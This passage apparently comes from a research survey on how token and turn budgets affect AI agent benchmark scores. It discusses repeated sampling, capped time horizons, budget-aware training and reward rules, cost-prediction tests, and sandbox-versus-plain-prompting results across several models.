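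Part of the HealthBench gain may come from grading errors. Compared with two stronger graders, the automatic grader used by McFadyen and colleagues scored 17.0% of submissions at least 0.2 too high and 18.1% at least 0.2 too low. They argue that these errors cancel out in the average. But counting the best of ten results can still inflate the score, because it benefits from errors in the agent's favour and can ignore the others. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is much more reliable, because its grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in the same check.

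The value of repeated runs can also be calculated. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c, k independent attempts cost kc and all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares methods by

−ln(1 − p) / c

which stays the same however many attempts one buys. Suppose a simple attempt costs $1 and succeeds 30% of the time. Five attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success, so an agent that costs $5 per run has to succeed more than 83% of the time to be the better purchase. In the paper's experiments, agents fell short of this standard. The calculation assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt at no cost, and that the chance of success is the same on every try. It also favours tasks that a single response can solve at all. If p is zero without a computer, no number of attempts will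 help.

Even within one kind of task, the method that scores higher can change with the budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared independent samples with a single agent loop at matched token budgets, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, independent samples solved 80.0% of the tasks and the loop solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, the samples solved 77.8% and the loop solved 93.3%. The loop needed enough tokens to use the feedback from its attempts.

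An evaluator can also combine the two approaches. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, divided a budget of 100 agents into ten teams of ten and kept the best team's result. This beat 100 separate agents on ten of 12 long tasks, which included formal proofs and optimising graphics-processor code. It also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tested one. A program could score every attempt in these experiments, which again limits how far the results apply to office work.

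### What newer models gain

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that its predecessors couldn't, succeeds more consistently or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. A task is within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two runs. Reliability is the share of runs on such a task that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run needs.

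The following estimates compare the newest model with the oldest on a task of average difficulty. They are the study's regression results converted into percentage points and percentages.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | −32* |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | +7* |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | +0.9* | −49 |
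| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Reach improved on every benchmark and reliability improved on all but HealthBench, but token savings were less consistent. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens, and this complicates the efficiency estimates. When McFadyen and colleagues kept only the tasks that every model could solve, the pattern was much the same. They couldn't repeat this check for FrontierMath because only four problems qualified.

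Despite this progress, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also finds that newer models reach higher scores and can use larger budgets, although scores level off beyond some number of tokens in every period it covers. It finds no consistent trend in how much each additional token adds. In the AISI study, newer models did gain more per tenfold increase in token budget on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but there was hardly any such trend on Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench.

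A better model can also reduce the need for a large budget. *OpenRUA* (2026) tested agents that control robots. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24.0% of episodes with a median of 301 turns, Opus 5 in 72.5% with 103 turns and Fable 5.1 in 75.0% with 73. Each success cost $93.30 with Sonnet 5, $18.90 with Opus 5 and $11.20 with Fable 5.1, although Sonnet 5 had the lowest price per token. A turn limit of 100 would have hurt Sonnet 5's results far more than Fable 5.1's. A low limit would therefore exaggerate the progress between models on these robot tasks, whereas it hides some of the progress on FrontierMath.

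### Time horizons under a cap

Researchers often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon. They estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then find the task length at which the agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon at 50% means the agent completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The agent may need more or less time than the person.

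Tasks that take people longer also need more tokens. AISI found this by comparing the time people need with the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 289 software and security tasks. It roughly estimates that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. The variation around this trend is large, and AISI hasn't tested whether the trend holds for other kinds of work.

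A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Suppose two agents both need one million tokens per hour of human work. The older one can handle tasks of up to two hours and the newer one tasks of up to ten. Under a cap of 50 million tokens, their measured horizons are 2 and 10 hours. Under a cap of 2.5 million, they are 2 and 2.5 hours, so the newer agent seems only slightly better. A trend line through results under the lower cap would rise too slowly.

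In AISI's security tests, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens made the strongest models' estimated time horizons several times longer and steepened the trend across recent models.

AISI still uses the lower cap for its regular estimates, as it explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A constant cap keeps results comparable over time. Without one, the strongest models solve so many of the available tasks that the researchers can't estimate the limit of their ability. Longer tasks would solve this problem better, but they are expensive to create and to time with human experts. A capped horizon can still be useful for tracking progress, as long as readers treat it as a result for that budget.

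Fewer, shorter runs can provide some of the same information as a full test. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs capped at one million tokens, while their full test used five runs on each of 107 tasks with a cap of 50 million. But they couldn't reliably predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so short runs don't replace long ones for measuring what an agent can do at its best.

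### Spending more per task or doing larger tasks

Agents now use far more tokens than they did a few years ago, which could mean that their progress depends on ever higher spending. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) separates two causes of this increase. Agents may take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may use more tokens on tasks of the same size to improve their chance of success. Greenblatt thinks only the second should be called "inference scaling".

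Suppose a professional charges $100 an hour and an agent completes a one-hour task for $3. If a newer agent completes a ten-hour task for $30, it costs ten times as much but still only 3% of what the person would charge. If the agent instead spends $30 on the one-hour task, its cost rises to 30% of the person's. Spending can keep rising as tasks get longer, but if it rises on tasks of the same length, the agent eventually costs as much as the person it replaces and no longer saves money.

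Greenblatt expects an agent's costs to rise roughly in proportion to task length at first, then much faster as the agent nears the limit of its ability. Better models extend the range in which costs stay proportional, and Greenblatt suspects that this explains most of the progress in 2025. The post illustrates the argument with invented curves, so it offers a way to analyse the data but does not test the argument.

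In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from METR's published curves. Ord divided the cost of a task at the edge of a model's ability by the time a person would need for it. For GPT-5, this gave about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks but $120, the hourly rate of a human software engineer, on two-hour tasks. Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord considers moderate evidence that part of the progress comes from unsustainable spending.

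This evidence has several weaknesses, some of which Ord acknowledges. It covers few models, and the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates that may have been several times too high. Some agents didn't submit their answers until the budget was almost gone, which makes success look more expensive than it had to be. Hourly costs are also bound to look high near the end of a curve, where more spending adds little. Those figures are a weaker guide to the cost of tasks well within a model's ability, which a company would hand over first.

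Larger token budgets seem affordable for office work. In Mak and colleagues' tests of professional analysis, the agents that had only bash cost about 22 to 27 cents per estimated hour of human work. Even ten times that would be far below a banker's or lawyer's hourly rate. But the agents scored below 50%, and because the budget wasn't varied, the experiment doesn't show whether more tokens would have prevented their mistakes.

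## Whether agents can keep to a stated budget

A harness can enforce a limit silently, so that the run ends without warning, or state it in the prompt. Stating the limit gives the agent a chance to plan, but in experiments from 2026 agents often underestimated the remaining work, recognised failure late or used up their tokens before writing an answer.

### What an announcement contains

The simplest way to state a budget to an agent is in turns. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) told the model before every action how many turns it was allowed, how many it had completed and how many remained.

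Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, told the agent its total budget at the start and added the remaining budget to the result of each turn. For token budgets, the agent also saw how many tokens its last turn had used, and had to begin each turn by stating how many it would use next.

Some prompts state a budget but leave the model to calculate how much remains. One prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gives a total of $10,000 for 500 questions, the price of a web search, and the number of searches made and questions answered so far. At $100 per search, an agent that has made 40 searches can afford 60 more. If 300 questions remain, it can search the web for one in five of them. Another version of the prompt gives the number of searches left.

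*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) introduced a "Budget Tracker", which begins with advice on how to behave at different budget levels, then shows the used and remaining calls for each tool every round. According to Lamb and colleagues, a larger budget alone didn't improve search agents, but reporting the budget could help large models when combined with strategies for planning and checking.

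### What a sensible agent would do

The best way to stay within a limit depends on what it counts. Suppose an agent has 10 turns to look up 30 invoices. If it looks up one per turn, it will fail, but a short script can fetch all 30 in one turn. If the limit is 10 calls to the invoice system, the script doesn't help, and the agent has to find a request that returns several invoices at once. Under a token budget, it also has to keep its reasoning short.

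As with joined shell commands, the agent can't react partway through a batch. In BabyAI, a text-based game in which an agent moves around a grid, one unrecognised move cancels the whole batch and still uses up the turn.

A sensible agent would also save a usable answer early and improve it later. In LLM-in-Sandbox, a saved file can earn credit even if the run reaches its limit. If the harness requires a submit action, the agent has to leave a turn for it.

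An agent should stop when its chance of success no longer justifies the cost of continuing. If a finished task is worth $5 and continuing costs 50 cents, the agent should continue only if its chance of success is above 10%. A benchmark that counts only successes does not reward stopping early, since a failed run scores zero however much it costs, but stopping early saves money for the person paying for the run.

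### Predicting the cost of the rest of a run

To stop at the right time, an agent has to know roughly how much work remains. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this as follows:

1. An agent works on a task, and the researchers record what each turn costs.
2. They return to each point in the run before the last turn and show the same model the history up to that point, the costs so far and the limit.
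3. The model gives a range for the cost still to come or answers "impossible".
4. The researchers compare its answer with what actually happened.

The estimates come from replays because estimating uses tokens, which would have changed the cost of a live run. If the true remaining cost is R and the model's range runs from L to H, an estimate on a successful run scores

max(0, 1 − (H − L)/R) if R lies within the range, and 0 otherwise.

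If a run needs 1,000 more tokens, an estimate of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8. An estimate of 600 to 1,500 scores 0.1 because the range is wide, and one of 500 to 900 scores 0 because it excludes the true value. Separate measures test whether the model can tell feasible runs from infeasible ones and whether it detects failures.

The tests covered programming problems from SWE-bench, questions that require searching for facts (Search-R1), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated business (Warehouse). In Warehouse, the model had to estimate money, time and storage space instead of tokens. The table shows how often the agents solved the tasks and, when they did, how often their estimated ranges contained the amount they still needed.

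| Model | SWE-bench, solved (%) | SWE-bench, range correct (%) | Search-R1, solved (%) | Search-R1, range correct (%) | Sokoban, solved (%) | Sokoban, range correct (%) | Warehouse, range correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9 | 30.3 | 75.8 | 23.1 | 56.2 | 46.4 | 35.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8 | 22.3 | 71.1 | 36.5 | 51.6 | 45.1 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8 | 23.2 | 53.9 | 20.7 | 39.1 | 8.8 | 50.2 |
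| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8 | 44.3 | 68.0 | 21.4 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3 | 6.5 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 10.8 | 17.3 |

Most of the ranges the models predicted did not contain the true cost. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of only about 0.35 between solving tasks and estimating their cost, and conclude that the two abilities are separate. The results for the four stronger models fit that conclusion, since their ranking changes from task to task. Qwen3 235B fits it less well, because it solved the fewest tasks and also had the lowest or nearly the lowest share of correct ranges on every task.

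For every model on every kind of task, estimates were more often too low than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted that success was possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. On Search-R1, three of the five models scored zero for detecting failures.

Even these late warnings could save tokens. If the harness had stopped each run at the first "impossible", it would have saved 28% of the tokens in failed runs with Opus 4.7 and 64% with GPT-5.2, with the other models in between. The overall success rate would have dropped by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Search-R1 runs were so short that stopping early would have saved almost no tokens.

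These savings apply only to failed runs and don't account for the tokens used to make the estimates. If failed runs use 40% of all tokens, halving their use lowers the total by 20%, before adding the tokens for the estimates.

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make such estimates for Sokoban. Its accuracy in judging whether a run could still succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were impossible, so a model that always gave the same valid answer would have scored 50%. The researchers acknowledge that much of the improvement therefore came from learning the required answer format. Precise estimates were harder. After further training, only 47% of the model's estimated ranges contained the amount the run actually used. Other small models trained on either Sokoban or Search-R1 kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on the other task,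 so the skill seems to depend heavily on the task.

### Switching off the limit

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents spend a real budget on work other than programming. Each agent received between 2.6 million and 5.6 million items and had one of three tasks: extracting a product attribute from shop listings (MAVE), judging whether products matched search queries (ESCI) or estimating whether a language model had written a document (RAID). Each agent had a sandbox with a shell, a GPU and internet access, and could call its own model from scripts.

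The limits were 10 hours and 5 million tokens. The token count weighted an output token as two uncached input tokens and a cached input token as a tenth of one. The token limit came to less than two tokens per item, so the agent couldn't query the model about each one. It had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a program or a small trained model. According to the instructions, the harness would stop the run at either limit, and two tools let the agent check what was left.

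Ten models each ran every task twice, for 60 runs in all. The harness stopped 21 runs at the token limit, and eight of these had no complete answer file. The other 39 runs ended when the agent declared the task complete.

GPT 5.6 Sol accounted for four of the eight runs without the required file. In one, a summary of its reasoning included the phrase "keeping an eye on the budget", but the agent then started a script that called the model thousands of times, and the budget soon ran out. A reminder at every turn wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because one command can use up the budget before the next turn begins. The script itself has to keep count, which was possible here because every response from the model included the usage charged for it.

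To find out how much the limits had lowered scores, the researchers repeated the 21 stopped runs with the same instructions but without enforcing the limits. They then recalculated each model's average for the task. The table shows their most notable examples, on scales where 1 is perfect.

| Model and task | Limit enforced | Limit not enforced | Second score relative to plain prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
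| Opus 5, RAID | 0.713 | 0.929 | higher |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, RAID | 0.500 | 0.800 | about 86% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, MAVE | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, ESCI | 0.198 | 0.272 | about 49% |

On RAID, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an agent that delivers nothing automatically receives that score. Part of the improvement may therefore come from delivering any answer, which the agent could also have done by saving a provisional file early. Each repeat was a new attempt rather than a continuation, so chance also affected the differences.

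Most runs still scored below plain prompting, in which the same model judged a sample of 1,000 items one at a time. Originally, 48 of the 60 runs fell below the 95% confidence interval for plain prompting, and 47 did with the repeats included. The comparison is demanding because plain prompting on every item would cost far more than the budget allowed. For Opus 5 on MAVE, it would have cost an estimated $27,914, while the agent spent $31.40 and scored nearly as high (0.461 against 0.483).

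Many poor results were not caused by running out of tokens. On ESCI, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saw the first 49 lines of the input file, ignored a warning that there were more, and submitted 49 answers with almost all of its budget unused. In both of its MAVE runs, Sonnet 5 used a small ready-made model without training it for the task, and scored 0.194 and 0.113, compared with 0.444 for plain prompting.

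Sonthalia and colleagues compared the agents with a fixed procedure, which used the same 5 million tokens to label a random sample with a cheap model and then trained two small models on the labels. The better of the two beat 31 of the 60 agent runs. A company with this kind of work should try such a script before paying for an agent to invent its own method.

### Varying the turn limit during training

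Developers can also train agents to work within a budget, usually with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. If every attempt has a generous turn limit, training does little to encourage the model to finish quickly.

Zhu and colleagues found that the benefits of such training shrank or disappeared when they lowered the limit. They attribute this to the model having become better at recovering from errors, which takes extra turns. When the trained and original models started from the same position, the trained model chose the better next step in only 46.8% of cases on programming tasks and 42.8% in a grid game called FrozenLake. After a deliberately introduced mistake, it did so in 67.3% and 65.7% of cases.

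Their alternative, BudgetMix, changes only the turn limit. For each training task, it picks one of ten limits at random, from 10% to 100% of the full number of turns, and states it in the prompt. The run ends at the limit, and the model earns a reward only if it has succeeded by then. There is no further penalty for running out of turns.

The table compares Qwen3-4B before training, after ordinary training and after BudgetMix. Both training methods use the same learning algorithm. A task counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

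| Task | Quarter limit, before (%) | Quarter limit, ordinary (%) | Quarter limit, BudgetMix (%) | Full limit, before (%) | Full limit, ordinary (%) | Full limit, BudgetMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (game) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder (programming) | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
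| BFCL (tool calls) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |

Across two model sizes and three learning algorithms, BudgetMix scored 7.5 points higher on average than ordinary training at a quarter of the limit and about 1.3 points higher at the full limit. Practice with short limits therefore didn't harm performance on long runs.

There is little evidence on how the model handles turn limits it wasn't trained on. It can handle some of them, since a quarter of the BFCL limit is 6 turns, which falls between the training limits of 5 and 8. Zhu and colleagues didn't report a test with more turns than the training maximum. Three of the four tasks are games or involve writing code, and BFCL is the closest to office work.

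### What to reward when a run goes over

Lamb and colleagues studied what should happen when an agent exceeds its budget during training. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on BabyAI and on AppWorld, where an agent carries out a user's requests by writing Python code that operates simulated apps. Each model handled one kind of budget: turns, app calls or generated tokens.

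Telling these small models their budget was not enough to make them keep to it. With 36 turns on AppWorld, the larger model completed only 37% of tasks within the budget before training, and the smaller one 19%. Training that rewarded success without regard to the budget helped, but the models still often exceeded it.

The researchers compared ten rules that made the reward depend on the budget. The table shows the reward that six of them would give for four possible runs with a budget of 20 turns. The last column gives the average gap, in percentage points, between each rule's rate of success within the budget and the best rule's.

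| Rule | Success in 16 turns | Success in 24 turns | Failure in 16 turns | Failure in 24 turns | Average gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | 1 | 0 (stopped at 20) | 0 | 0 (stopped at 20) | 7.56 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 3.82 |
| Dual | 1 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0 | −0.6 to −0.1 | 2.92 |

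Dual combines a penalty that grows with the overrun with another that rises during training if more than 5% of runs at that budget go over. It had the smallest average gap. Gate-Neg generally kept the most runs within budget but had fewer successes, perhaps because the agent became too cautious near the limit. Most comparisons used a single training run per rule, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

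Comparing Trunc with Gate is more informative because both give the same rewards in the table. Trunc stops the run at the limit, while Gate lets it continue but gives it no reward. Under Gate, the model can learn from its actions after the limit, since training discourages them whenever another attempt at the same task earned a reward. BudgetMix also stops runs at the limit, so letting them continue might improve it, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test this.

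With a budget of 10 turns, agents trained with the budget-dependent rewards Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 app calls per turn, compared with about one for agents trained on success alone. With 32 turns, the first group made 1.5 to 1.6. All the agents had prompts that included advice to batch calls, but only the first group learned to do it more when turns were scarce.

This skill carried over to new limits. The larger model was trained on AppWorld with budgets of 10 to 29 turns, and the stronger rules kept their advantage when it was tested with 4 to 36 turns. Without further training, they also generally did better than the untrained model on ASTRA, a set of assistant tasks involving email, calendars and contacts. However, Lamb and colleagues adapted ASTRA so that the agent could still work through Python, and they tested only turn budgets there. On BabyAI, they tested only the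 budgets used in training.

No rule kept every run within its budget, so a user with a strict limit still needs the harness to enforce it.

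## Sandbox against plain prompting: results by kind of task

In an experiment first published in January 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested whether giving a model a sandboxed computer improves on a single response. Seven models answered the same questions with and without the LLM-in-Sandbox computer, and the sandbox raised the score in 34 of 42 comparisons. On average, scores rose most in mathematics and did not rise in biomedicine.

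### Seven models and six kinds of task

Cheng and colleagues tested seven models as released, without extra training for the sandbox. They were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three large Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2) and two smaller Qwen3 models. Qwen3-Coder specialises in programming, and Qwen3-4B is a general model with only four billion parameters.

| Kind of task | Benchmark | Questions | Grading |
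|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 30, each attempted 16 times | program that compares mathematical expressions |
| Physics | UGPhysics | 650, from 13 undergraduate subjects | language model |
| Chemistry | ChemBench | 450, from nine kinds of task | exact match |
| Biomedicine | MedXpertQA | 500 | exact match |
| Long documents | AA-LCR | 100, each attempted 4 times | language model |
| Instruction following | IFBench | 300 | program that checks each constraint |

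The AIME is an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The chemistry and biomedicine questions are multiple choice. IFBench answers must meet constraints that a program can check, such as the requirement that the three sentences about medieval history have the same length.

In plain prompting, a model could write up to about 65,000 tokens in its one response. The cap for a whole sandbox run was roughly the same, except on long-document tasks. The sandbox had internet access, so a model might have found the published answers online. Cheng and colleagues reworded the questions to prevent this and read a sample of the trajectories to check that the reasoning was genuine.

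### The scores

Each cell shows the score in per cent with plain prompting, then with the sandbox.

| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Instruction following | Chemistry | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.6 → 92.2 | 46.7 → 52.5 | 59.3 → 72.0 | 83.3 → 84.4 | 37.0 → 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | 87.8 → 97.9 | 41.0 → 45.8 | 71.3 → 78.3 | 81.1 → 81.6 | 55.8 → 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.8 → 97.7 | 37.6 → 45.2 | 60.3 → 74.7 | 76.7 → 77.8 | 38.8 → 41.6 |
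| MiniMax-M2 | 71.3 → 76.3 | 30.3 → 35.8 | 73.0 → 61.3 | 54.0 → 68.4 | 26.2 → 28.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 90.2 → 94.4 | 40.6 → 42.3 | 65.0 → 68.7 | 74.4 → 77.6 | 40.4 → 35.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 26.0 → 41.5 | 23.9 → 28.9 | 34.7 → 40.3 | 48.7 → 54.0 | 14.4 → 18.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0 → 32.5 | 22.9 → 25.6 | 33.7 → 29.0 | 56.4 → 49.3 | 10.2 → 9.4 |
| Average change | +5.1 | +4.7 | +3.9 | +2.6 | −0.4 |

On long documents, six models gained between 0.5 and 6.2 points and Qwen3-Coder lost 0.7.

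Qwen3-4B accounts for four of the eight losses. In Cheng and colleagues' table, GPT-5 lost 6.8 points and Kimi K2 lost 5.0 in biomedicine, and MiniMax-M2 lost 11.7 in instruction following. These three results contradict the paper's conclusion that strong models benefit consistently in every domain.

Fourteen of the 42 differences are smaller than three points, which chance could easily produce with samples of this size. Most of these are in biomedicine and long documents, and three are in chemistry. The mathematics differences are all larger than four points, but they come from only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Qwen3-Coder's gain of 15.5 points, the largest, is equivalent to solving between four and five more problems. Sixteen attempts per problem make the average for those 30 more precise, but they don't show how the models would do on a different set.

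Point differences also understate how much the sandbox helped the models that were already good at mathematics. GPT-5 and DeepSeek could not have gained 15 points, because each got less than 15% of answers wrong without the sandbox. With it, GPT-5's share of wrong answers fell from 12.2% to 2.1%, and DeepSeek's from 10.2% to 2.3%.

### What the models did in each subject

A computer is useful in competition mathematics because a program can try every candidate answer or test a formula on small cases. To measure how often models did this, Cheng and colleagues searched the models' commands for typical patterns, such as equation solvers, loops of more than 100 steps and functions that list combinations. Among the models that used the sandbox well, 43.4% of mathematics turns contained one of these patterns. Simple arithmetic doesn't match them, so the share of turns with some calculation was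 probably higher.

Physics is the only subject in which all seven models gained, even the smallest. Undergraduate physics problems often end in a calculation, and a model that has set up the right equation can still make a mistake solving it without running code.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the high use of outside resources in chemistry, at 18.4% of turns, to models installing specialised packages. But that figure also includes web requests and any turn that uses a chemistry library such as RDKit. With the sandbox, four models that already scored at least 74% gained between 0.5 and 3.2 points, while MiniMax-M2 rose from 54.0% to 68.4%. Perhaps the software supplied facts about molecules that the other models could work out without it.

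The sandbox helps with instruction following because a script counts characters better than a model does. Claude gained 12.7 points and DeepSeek 14.4. This does not easily explain the result for MiniMax-M2, which had the best score of all seven models with plain prompting but fell 11.7 points to fifth place with the sandbox. A lucky score in the plain test is unlikely to account for a drop that large on 300 questions.

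Biomedicine had the shortest runs, averaging 6.5 turns compared with 12.6 across all subjects. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the models didn't make full use of the computer, but it could equally mean that the computer was of little use for these questions. A question that describes a patient's symptoms and asks for the most likely diagnosis requires no calculation, so the instruction to derive every answer with code suits it badly. The two models whose scores fell most in the sandbox, GPT-5 and Kimi K2, also had the highest scores with plain prompting. They may already have had sound medical judgement, and writing a script may have interfered with it.

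These explanations are plausible but untested. The counts show which actions were common in subjects where scores rose, not whether those actions produced the correct answers. Testing that would require removing one function at a time, such as network access in chemistry.

### A small model lost in its own computer

Qwen3-4B took almost twice as many turns per task as the other models, but did much less with them.

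| | Six other models | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per task | 12.6 | 23.7 |
| Turns with outside resources (%) | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Turns with file operations (%) | 21.1 | 2.9 |
| Turns with computation (%) | 12.5 | 2.9 |

Multiplying the rows gives about 0.7 turns with computation per task for Qwen3-4B and 1.6 for the others. Qwen3-4B's low percentages therefore aren't simply the result of spreading the same work over more turns, and more turns would hardly have helped it.

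Knowing a subject and being able to use a computer for it are different skills. With plain prompting, Qwen3-4B beat Qwen3-Coder by 20 points in mathematics and nearly 8 in chemistry, but in the sandbox Qwen3-Coder led by 9 points in mathematics and almost 5 in chemistry. Qwen3-Coder needed only 9.5 turns per task, and 11.1% of those turns involved computation. A developer who chooses a model for agent work based on plain-prompting scores could therefore pick the wrong one.

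Cheng and colleagues call a model "strong" if it scored higher with the sandbox than without. Their finding that strong models benefit is therefore partly true by definition. The comparison between the two Qwen models is more informative and points to practice with tools as the likely cause. Training in the sandbox later removed Qwen3-4B's losses.

### Tokens and time

The sandbox usually uses more tokens than plain prompting. Cheng and colleagues measured token use for four models they ran on their own server. The table gives thousands of tokens per question, first with plain prompting and then with the sandbox. It leaves out long documents.

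| Kind of task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiniMax-M2 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.9 → 16.8 | 22.4 → 20.9 | 25.7 → 14.9 | 2.5 → 10.4 |
| Physics | 8.2 → 11.6 | 8.1 → 7.7 | 10.0 → 13.6 | 1.5 → 6.5 |
| Chemistry | 3.6 → 22.0 | 9.4 → 10.9 | 5.3 → 13.2 | 0.6 → 10.5 |
| Biomedicine | 2.5 → 11.5 | 3.2 → 6.9 | 4.2 → 9.8 | 0.7 → 4.2 |
| Instruction following | 2.4 → 14.9 | 4.2 → 8.8 | 6.0 → 9.6 | 1.6 → 8.9 |
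| Average | 6.3 → 15.4 | 9.5 → 11.0 | 10.2 → 12.2 | 1.4 → 8.1 |

Averaged over these five kinds of task, the sandbox used about 1.2 times as many tokens as plain prompting for MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2, 2.4 times as many for DeepSeek and 5.9 times as many for Qwen3-Coder. Cheng and colleagues report that the sandbox used 0.5 to 0.8 times as many tokens overall, but that saving comes entirely from long documents, which the sandbox stores as files instead of placing in the prompt.

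Kimi K2 in mathematics is the exception. It used 42% fewer tokens with the sandbox and still scored 4.2 points higher, presumably because a short program replaced pages of written reasoning. Qwen3-Coder wrote very little in plain prompting and used more tokens with the sandbox, so part of its large gain in mathematics may come from working longer rather than from having a computer.

These figures are transcript lengths. In cumulative tokens, the sandbox would use even more.

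A run can use more tokens without taking longer. Between 37% and 51% of the tokens in a sandbox run came from the computer, and a server can read these in parallel, whereas the model has to generate its own tokens one at a time. Running the commands took less than 4% of the total time. With the sandbox, the server completed 2.2 times as many questions per minute as with plain prompting for MiniMax-M2, about the same number for Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder, and 0.6 times as many for DeepSeek. Cheng and colleagues give these speeds only as averages over all tasks, including those with long documents, so the sandbox's relative speed was probably lower for short questions alone.

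### Newer models with and without tools

All seven models are out of date. For newer models, AI companies often publish two scores on the 2,500-question Humanity's Last Exam, one with tools and one without. R&D World (2026) collected several of these pairs in June from the companies' system cards and launch materials.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
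| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | +8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | +7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | +5.5 |

Models that scored higher without tools gained less from them. Between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the score without tools rose by 2.2 points while the score with tools stayed almost the same. This may be because newer models have already learned more of the information the tools would provide, but four models from two companies are too few to establish a trend.

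"With tools" also includes much more here than a shell and a file editor. According to a summary of Anthropic's system card, *Humanity’s Last Exam*, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages, run code and call its tools from programs. The harness compacted the model's context every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 3 million. Many questions on the exam test specialist knowledge, so web search may well matter more than code, but a single combined score can't separate their effects.

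The token budget may also account for some of the difference. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, a larger budget alone raised scores on this exam by 11.9 points.

A model with web access could also find answers online, because people discuss the exam's questions there. Anthropic blocked websites known to contain such discussions, for both the search tool and the page reader. Another Claude model then checked every transcript for answers taken from such sources, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong. If some cases escaped this check, the with-tools score is slightly too high.

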